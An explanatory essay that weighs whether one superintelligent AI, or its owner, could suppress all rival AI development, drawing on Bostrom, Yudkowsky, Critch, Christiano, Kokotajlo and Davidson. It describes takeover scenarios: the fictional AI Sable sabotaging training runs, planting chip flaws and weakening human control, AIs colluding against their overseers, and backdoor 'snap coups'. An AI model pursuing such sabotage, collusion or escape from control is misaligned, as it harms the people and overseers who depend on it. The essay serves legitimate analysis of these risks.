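# Could a single AI system stop all rival AI development worldwide?

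## The claim and what would have to be true

Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have expected the first superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be the only one. On this view, its ability and head start could let it stop every later project from producing a competitor, through sabotage, armed force, law or control of the specialised chips on which AI runs. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes a short version of the claim, that the forerunner could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

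In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. Writers now call this an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A project that entered such a period slightly ahead of its rivals might leave it far ahead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of essays on the subject, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, with the term "pivotal act" for using an AI to halt all competing projects.

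In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a singleton, which he defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It could block every threat, internal or external, to its own "existence and supremacy", and it could effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton need not be an AI, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, but that estimate covers every route, including slow political union, and not just the first superintelligent AI shutting down its rivals. He included that route, writing that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up.

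In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead of this size a "decisive strategic advantage". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". An actor can hold such an advantage without using it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI able to cause a catastrophe may still be unable to stop a laboratory on another continent from training a model.

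If no one achieves a decisive strategic advantage, the result is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. One of them might still gain a decisive advantage later.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* ties the term more closely to rival development. Under its definition, an actor has the advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's progress towards stronger technology while continuing its own. That comes close to suppression, which means preventing all other parties from building AI that could challenge the first system, by any means and for as long as it takes. Suppression requires less than ruling the world, since a suppressor could leave borders and elections alone as long as nobody trained a rival. It is unclear how much less it requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists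 as open questions whether destroying nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether propaganda and persuasion could substitute for weapons.

### What a suppressor would have to reach

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

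The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce the weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Jared Kaplan of the developer Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. It needs less hardware than pre-training but more skilled labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

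Compute means both the chips and data centres that do this work and the number of operations they perform. The largest concentrations of compute are hard to hide. In November 2026, the largest AI data centre tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a site like that costs around $44 billion per gigawatt. Such a site also shows up in satellite images and building permits.

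A suppressor would start to have trouble with smaller data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its tracker covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The tracker leaves out most older facilities, and centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find. A government with inspectors and spies would find more than a research group with satellite pictures, but it would have to find far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A rival that kept 100,000 of them would have under 1 per cent of the stock, but that is a fleet of the size developers use for pre-training.

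It might need even fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. Many proposals for an international agreement depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, and backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. A reply points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

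Ownership is far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-known developers, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

Besides chips, a rival can build on existing models and researchers' knowledge. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which cannot be recalled once released. A group that starts from one skips pre-training, the stage that needs the most hardware. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities. Researchers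 can also take the methods they know to other employers or countries. So a complete ban would have to deal with buildings, chips, chip factories, files and people.

### Five conditions

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) presents the claim as a chain of steps called the dominance doctrine. AI that automates AI research gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. The owner uses this lead to develop new weapons and defences, which give it a decisive strategic advantage. The owner then uses that advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and its dominance becomes permanent.

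The last step hides most of the difficulty. It runs together finding and stopping every rival, living through the response, and keeping the ban in place afterwards. With those separated, the claim needs five things to be true:

1. The first system has a real lead.
2. The lead converts into usable power.
3. That power reaches every rival project.
4. The campaign survives retaliation.
5. The ban lasts.

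A rival project is any company, state, group or other AI system that could build comparably powerful AI. The gaps between projects are short today. The best open-weight model trails the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A gap of that length could still matter if AI progress became fast enough.

An actor can also gain a great deal of power without being able to stop every rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will, from lesser superweapons. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure would be a lesser superweapon, because the victim would still have its nuclear deterrent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines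 a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

The AI system would have to disable every rival project strong enough to matter. A campaign that disabled 95 per cent of rivals could still fail if any of the remaining 5 per cent were that strong.

Suppose that each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. Someone could think every single step likely and still have to conclude that the whole probably fails. (The 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these probabilities.)

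The phrase "given that the ones before it hold" matters because the steps are not independent. An enormous lead would make every later step easier. Suppose explosive and slow AI progress are equally likely, and each condition has a probability of 0.95 if progress is explosive and 0.65 if it is slow. Each condition still averages 0.8, but the chance of all five is about 0.44, compared with 0.33 if they were independent. Dependence can also make later steps harder, since the further a campaign reaches into nuclear-armed states, the more reason they have to retaliate. A step can still succeed after one method fails, because an actor whose cyberattack fails may turn to bribery or drones. The probability assigned to each step therefore has to cover all the methods together, or the product will be too low.

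### Who does the suppressing, and for how long

The probabilities also depend on who is trying to stop rival development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect superintelligence to let a state or a non-state actor take over the world. They add that an AI beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". That gives three cases: an AI acting alone, one backed by a company, and one backed by a state.

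An AI acting alone starts with no territory, army or legal right to any chips, and would have to get all of these by theft, purchase or persuasion. However, it may be harder to deter than any government, because it has no population of its own and threats against cities would not work if it cared nothing for the people in them.

A company has chips, money and staff, but it is also subject to a government. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an AI laboratory with a secret drone swarm, which is useful only while the state does not know about it. In KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano thought a dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets forcibly confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. KatjaGrace made the similar point that the United States might have dominated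 the world with the first atomic bombs, but any small group inside the project would have found this hard. If a developer rents its chips, the provider can also cut off its access.

A state can pass laws, station troops and make threats in public. The United States has an advantage that no other country has, because the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are American. But other states can see a national programme coming and prepare for it. The three kinds can also blend, for instance if a government nationalises a company, or if an AI manipulates the officials who believe they control it. Even so, showing that the American state could do something is poor evidence that an AI could do it on its own.

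A permanent ban has to stop rivals from rebuilding, while a one-time setback only destroys or disables what they have now. The difference is large because rivals could rebuild quickly. Epoch AI reports that the biggest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Destroying data centres would therefore cause only a limited delay unless the suppressor also disrupted the supply of chips. A delay might be enough if the leader used it to get too far ahead to catch, but the argument would then depend much more on the leader's continued progress than on the attack.

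A permanent ban must also hold against insiders. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI attempting any of this, so all the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on risks from future AI capabilities relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Conceptual arguments can expose the assumptions behind the claim, but they cannot establish that the assumptions are true. Formal models make such assumptions more precise but have the same limit. For example, a model can show what follows if research gets harder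 at a certain rate, but the result is reliable only if that rate is accurate.

Engineering studies can estimate how many sites a ban would have to watch or disable, but not whether armed governments would tolerate it. Export controls are a closer test, because a powerful state has tried to keep chips from its rivals. But people run those controls, and slowing a rival is easier than stopping everyone permanently. Measurements of the gap between developers show how quickly rivals catch up under present conditions, which an intelligence explosion would change. Tests of AI systems show some of what current models can do, but provide little evidence about the most a later model could do.

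The historical record includes real attacks, retaliation and rebuilding, but the cases are few and none of the attackers was superintelligent. Strategic analysis can work out what states would have reason to do, although frightened leaders do not always act on those reasons. Scenarios and war games are good for finding moves that analysts had missed, but they are a poor guide to how likely those moves are. Each added detail makes a story feel more probable, even though it can only make the story less probable.

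## Conceptual arguments for and against a first-mover monopoly

### Bostrom's argument

In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether one project could end up dictating the future by comparing two lengths of time. One is the gap between the leading project and the runner-up, which ran from a few months to a few years in the historical cases he looked at, according to KatjaGrace's summary. The other is the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the gap is six months and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence more than five months before its nearest rival begins its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month gap matters little, and several projects will go through it at the same time.

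A rival can also begin its takeoff before the leader finishes and still lose. If progress keeps accelerating, most of the gain in capability comes at the end, so a project a few weeks behind could be far weaker than the leader when the leader finishes.

Bostrom also thought copying would be slow, because a rival that watched the leader closely would still need months to switch to the better method. In KatjaGrace's reading group, the commenter Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. DanielFilan answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware. These delays are real, but Larks's objection is stronger now than in 2014. A thief who copied a finished model's weights could run the model without understanding how the leader made it, so the leader would have to guard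 the weights throughout the takeoff.

The second half of the argument explains why an AI would use a lead that human powers have left unused, as the United States did with its early atomic monopoly. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* quotes Bostrom's list of human inhibitions: "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". A bounded utility function means that beyond some point, having more hardly matters. Suppose a government controls a fifth of the world's resources and has a plan with an even chance of winning everything and an even chance of losing everything. Most governments would refuse, since they have enough already and a lot to lose. An AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their amount would accept, because half of everything is more than a fifth. (A rival's AI might be just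 as reckless in resisting.)

Coordination problems bear more directly than willingness on whether suppression could work. A human group that tried to take over the world would have to worry about leaks, defectors and officers who refused orders, while an AI made up of copies with identical goals would not. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* accepts this and adds that such an AI would avoid much of the waste found in large human organisations.

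This argument assumes that the copies share the same goals and work for the same master. KatjaGrace points out that a developer might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each modified for the buyer's purposes. Together, the copies could then be more capable than all of humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because they wouldn't be on the same side. A leader could avoid this by keeping its AI to itself, but would then give up the income that pays for its chips.

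### How a superintelligence might forestall a competitor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as a whole, which would include stopping rival AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their main reasons. An AI can copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to grow up. The copies can work around the clock towards one goal and think much faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares believe these advantages would let even an AI on the level of a moderately gifted human genius win. They say they can't predict how it would win, but compare it to playing against Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human with moves that nobody can predict.

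Unlike a chess player, who starts with the same pieces as the opponent, a newly built AI would start with almost none of the world's weapons, factories or territory. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes the related objection that intelligence is not the same as power. Even with very good simulations, inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

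*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates suppression in more detail through a long story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable corrupts rival companies' training runs, stirs up scandals, turns researchers against their employers and gets subtle flaws into newly manufactured chips. All of this takes few resources and is hard to trace. But Sable can't reach some military laboratories, because their networks have no outside connection. It then starts to consider the far more drastic step of weakening human control in general, while keeping the infrastructure it still needs. So even in a story written to make the danger vivid, covert sabotage isn't enough to reach every rival.

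The world in the story is also very passive. Kraus notes that it has no meaningful AI regulation, that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and that nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic today, and even less plausible for a future in which AI systems are as capable as Sable.

A real Sable might also have capable opponents. Kraus suggests that billions of competent AI agents might exist before the first superintelligence, and that some might resist a takeover. In the book's online supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. They compare the situation to a city nominally governed by a few children, where warring factions of sociopaths would eventually notice that they could stop fighting and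 take the children's treasure.

Collusion between AIs could take control away from humans but leave several AIs in power, or it could lead to a joint monopoly. The essay *Paths to singleton* describes a bargain in which a weaker AI surrenders and the stronger one changes its own goals in return. If the weaker AI held 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger would agree to spend up to 30 per cent on what the weaker one wanted. The merged AI could then shut out everyone else. The weaker AI would need a way to verify that the stronger one had changed its goals before giving up its own defences.

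### Pivotal acts and the problem of rebuilding

Some people who fear a hostile superintelligence think that the makers of a safe one should suppress rival AI development first. This is the best-known kind of pivotal act, which Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes as a single act large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which most AI runs. In a reply to Critch, he explained that he chose this stark example "to be frank about these things being scary", since vague plans sound milder than they are.

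One of the gentler versions, proposed by a commenter on Critch's post, would use AI to make fast-running digital emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene only where one became dangerous. This would destroy much less property but require just as much access to other people's laboratories.

Critch objects to the intention as well as the act. If a laboratory plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its competitors will be afraid and race harder to finish first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and one of them might decide that the boss is the danger and steal a copy of the AI to use against the company. Critch's argument also implies that a rival or government that believed in the plan would have good reason to attack early, because the laboratory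 is easiest to stop before its AI is finished.

One reply is that the laboratory's earlier attitude hardly matters, because once it has a superhuman, trustworthy AI, the AI will tell it whether a pivotal act is wise and persuade it accordingly. That may be true of the final decision, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about the years before, when rivals can judge the laboratory only by its stated intentions. Another commenter worried that a taboo on pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if one turned out to be necessary, and that extra steps would slow down the most careful projects.

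Critch would rather get the same result through many institutions, each doing a part. The post's example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI by electromagnetic pulse. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. In the same discussion, one commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 per cent, and another gave about the same odds to a distributed process like Critch's. Neither explained how they got their number. They traced much of their disagreement to whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden.

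Yudkowsky's questions also apply to burning GPUs. Destroying chips has no lasting effect unless someone also stops people from making more. Engineers would still know how to build them, and governments that had lost their data centres would have a new reason to hurry. An AI could leave behind machines that destroyed every GPU they found, but designers would then try to make AI chips that the machines didn't recognise. The suppressor would need continuing control over factories, research and the people who do it, so most of a pivotal act would be permanent policing.

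A dominant AI might not have to eliminate every rival. In KatjaGrace's reading group, a commenter called SteveG thought that another AI could survive unobtrusively in some niche for tens of thousands of years. Sebastian Hagen replied that the dominant AI could tolerate this as long as it capped the power that others could acquire. Suppression requires only that cap, which is much easier to enforce than a ban on every rival program. But enforcing it gets harder over time if better methods let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

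### Arguments that power would stay divided

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that a single project could get so far ahead. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations, spread over many parties who would trade and copy them. He drew partly on nine years as an AI researcher, in which, as quoted by KatjaGrace, he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and found that getting many details right mattered more. On this view, the leader never gains much of a lead, because no one team can find all the details before the others do.

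The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, suggests that an architecture can make a large difference. But Google published it and the whole field adopted it, which is the kind of spreading that Hanson had in mind.

Automated research would challenge Hanson's argument more seriously. The many small improvements he describes keep rivals competitive only while finding them takes more researchers than one project can employ. A leader with a million AI researchers could find them itself and publish nothing. It would still have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips and get some knowledge from outside, such as how a factory or an army behaves in practice. Rivals might also have automated researchers. Hanson's conclusion could therefore still hold, but it would depend on how evenly chips and research systems were distributed rather than on the nature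 of innovation.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises the sceptics' position, then argues against it with a simple model of leads. The sceptics expect something like the Industrial Revolution, in which growth was continuous and spread between countries through trade and theft. On this view, other projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions would form to balance its power.

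Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom sceptics often cite, argued in 2014 that the leader would be too small to outcompete the rest of the world. A small group with better technology usually sells it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the technology to itself, it still does less research than the rest of the world unless its advantage is enormous. Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even then, it would produce only about $10 trillion of a world output that was roughly $80 trillion at the time. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

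Budgets have since grown, and one of the largest data centres now costs over $40 billion. A project that spent $50 billion would need a 200-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, which is still a huge jump but a fiftieth of the size of the one Christiano described.

A reader called diegocaleiro objected that the project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it might be enough to overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that theft works only if the AI is better at theft than the world is at preventing it, and that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He thought an advanced AI might do well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared by then.

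Christiano also described an exception, which automated research makes much more important. If AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent of the resources that mattered. He thought this unlikely, since people would probably see it coming. But once AI does the research, a project's share of the world's research depends on its share of compute and how efficiently it uses that compute, and compute is already highly concentrated. A leader with a tenth of the world's AI compute would outdo everyone else combined if its systems did more than nine times as much research per chip as everyone else's. Christiano's objection is therefore weaker when applied to a lead in software than to a lead in armies or factories, where a small organisation with brilliant designs still has to build things.

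K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether there would be a single actor. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and people would combine them as needed. Services of this kind would also automate AI research. No system would need long-term goals of its own, so none would have a reason or the means to disable the others.

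Because Drexler's picture already includes automated research, automation alone can't refute it. It also has some economic support. *Paths to singleton* notes that even a project that kept its methods secret might earn the most by renting out its AI, which rivals could then use to build their own. But the same essay adds that if improving its AI became more profitable than any other investment, the leader could end sales and put all the AI's work into further improvement. A government could also order a set of obedient services to sabotage foreign laboratories. Drexler's argument therefore counts against an AI taking over on its own initiative, but much less against a state or company seeking a monopoly.

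*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* accepts that the leader could achieve superintelligence but argues that it would not gain power quickly enough to stop its rivals. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. During a similar delay, rivals can make the same discovery from the same published science. They also need only enough capability to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the ability to dominate. The leader may not even know that some of its rivals exist.

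The claim about resistance is true in some cases and doubtful in others. Disconnecting one laboratory from the internet is much quicker than learning to break into every laboratory, but developing and distributing a vaccine could easily take longer than releasing an engineered virus. Automated research would also shorten the interval for whoever had it, at least until the leader had to build and test something physical. The argument about hidden competitors relies on Bostrom's suggestion that a small team might be able to build a powerful AI from a few basic principles. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rivals best able to hide are probably states.

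### One AI or many

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues set it out in 2025, restates the case for a monopoly in terms of great-power competition. They assembled it from public statements by AI executives, researchers and analysts, so it shows what its supporters believe, not whether they are right. Supporters answer several of the sceptics' points. They argue that if chips or energy held back research, AI could help to design and produce better chips. The new weapons, in their view, might include missile defences that could blunt a nuclear attack, large drone swarms, and cyberattacks that disabled a rival's ability to retaliate. They also argue that once AI was improving itself, any lead could only grow.

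That last claim is much stronger than the rest of the doctrine requires. Whether a gap grows depends on how fast each side improves and how much leaks from one to the other, which is the subject of formal models. The doctrine also assumes that people would keep control of the superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect equally fast progress but think that humans would lose control. Both camps can accept that one actor ends up dominant, but they disagree over whether it would be a government or the AI. Supporters of a "replacement doctrine", which covers most other views, expect AI to take over many jobs without any one actor prevailing over the rest.

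Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope to avoid an attack. They want a coalition of democracies to get so far ahead that its rivals see they have lost and accept a deal that limits the spread of advanced AI. The rivals would then do much of the suppressing themselves. But they would have to believe both that the lead was real and that the winner would keep its promises after they had given up the means to resist. The winner might also lose control of its own system. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which an engineer or a foreign hacker hides a backdoor in the system and takes control of it. Even Bostrom's united AI, which has no disloyal staff, could end up serving such a person.

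Other recent writing contrasts a world ruled by a single AI with one where many AIs are in rough balance. For one AI to win, it must double its abilities in much less time than the length of its lead. If each improvement requires a new training run of several months, a leader three months ahead may be no more than one generation ahead when it has to act. Software changes that need no retraining could come much faster, and they are the leader's best chance of turning a short lead into a long one.

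Even then, a leader that is stronger than each of its rivals may be weaker than all of them together. Suppose that strength adds up, and that the leader has 30 per cent of the total while seven others have 10 per cent each. The leader could beat any two of them, but four could defeat it. Those four would have to recognise the threat in time and trust each other enough to act, and the leader would have a strong reason to offer one of them a deal to stay out.

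## Models of whether a lead widens or closes

### Leads in years and leads in ideas

Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted this but argued that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He estimated that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, so he put the chance that some project would become able to take over at 30 per cent or more.

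In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can lead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Each project publishes each discovery or keeps it secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. If having more ideas also makes a project discover faster, the leader's stock of secrets grows faster than anyone else's.

A leading project that hoards its technology must also keep it secret. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought that technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from a single project. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research far more than it would speed up leaks and spying, which would still depend on people and institutions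 working at human speed.

A few months later, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. The others need three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 300 give a lead of only 0.3 years, and staying three years ahead would take 3,000. He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Published research is like a tailwind that pushes both cars. If the tailwind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

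A reader replied that the power to dominate might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo allowed that it might, and his original scaling rule supports this view. A 30-year lead at 100 discoveries a year is 3,000 discoveries, and so is a 3-year lead at 1,000 a year. If the time lead needed to dominate shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, the leader must be 3,000 discoveries ahead at any pace. A leader that is 300 ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs, both before and after progress accelerates. On this reading, faster progress helps the leader only if it can accumulate more discoveries that its rivals lack.

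History could help decide between the two measures. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether the number of years' lead that a state needs for military dominance has fallen as discoveries have come faster. If it has, ideas are probably the better measure. The better measure may also depend on the kind of power. An attacker can use a new way of breaking into computers the day an AI finds it, but a missile defence needs factories and tests. A leader who is four months ahead might not finish building one in that time, however many ideas it had.

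### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage. The country that leads in AI would keep growing until everyone else's economy was negligible beside its own.

Under ordinary exponential growth this can't happen. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the one that starts twice as big stays twice as big. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of physical work, could change that. Output could pay for more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output, so bigger economies would grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

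Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Take k = 0.05, with one country starting at 2 and another at 1. At t = 5, the larger economy has reached 4 and the smaller about 1.33, so the ratio has grown from 2 to 3. At t = 9, they are at 20 and about 1.82, and the ratio is 11. At t = 10, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe growth up to some point before then.

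The lead in time never changes in this example. The smaller country reaches 2, the larger one's starting level, at t = 10 and reaches 4 at t = 15, ten units late each time. Davidson's widening gap and Kokotajlo's constant one are therefore the same gap in different units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns of this problem for AI in general. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Whether a lead is widening may therefore depend on the scale used to measure capability, unlike a lag measured in months.

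The smaller country's output also nearly doubles by t = 9. It has a much smaller share of the world economy than before, but more to spend on chips. Outgrowing a rival does not stop it from building AI unless the leader also uses its wealth to stop it.

The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries that trade grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone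 else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover everything ASML knows, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, before it could make more of those chips alone. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the leader with more than half of the total. The leader could threaten such a break to get favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss.

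He finds the third objection, that technology spreads, much harder to answer. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computation. According to Davidson, even that graph made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can take apart chips and robots. The leader's companies would also want to sell AI abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales.

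The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending the present controls on chip exports. The coalition would then be containing its authoritarian rivals, and its members would have to agree on who could build what. He adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources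 in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Throughout, he sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack first.

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots and had nine months before another company caught up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with around $1.7 trillion. He later added that it would be better to start the estimate from the AI at the end of an intelligence explosion, when faster doubling is more plausible. He still thinks the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would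 have strong reasons to step in.

### How fast technology spreads

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that automated research would sharply reduce leaks, because few people would know the important secrets and a foreign government can't place a human spy among programs in a data centre. He also argued that copying would be too slow. Human engineers in another country would take months or years to understand one of the leader's products, and if the leader's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, that product would be obsolete by then.

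Davidson answered that the engineers in the other country would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. He also thought that spies and hackers accounted for only a small part of the spread of technology, compared with sales and publications. He and Kokotajlo disagreed largely about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that a six-month lag during a very fast intelligence explosion could be too large for copying to close. But he expected the explosion to level off eventually, and other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo thought the leader would use the intervening months to slow them down.

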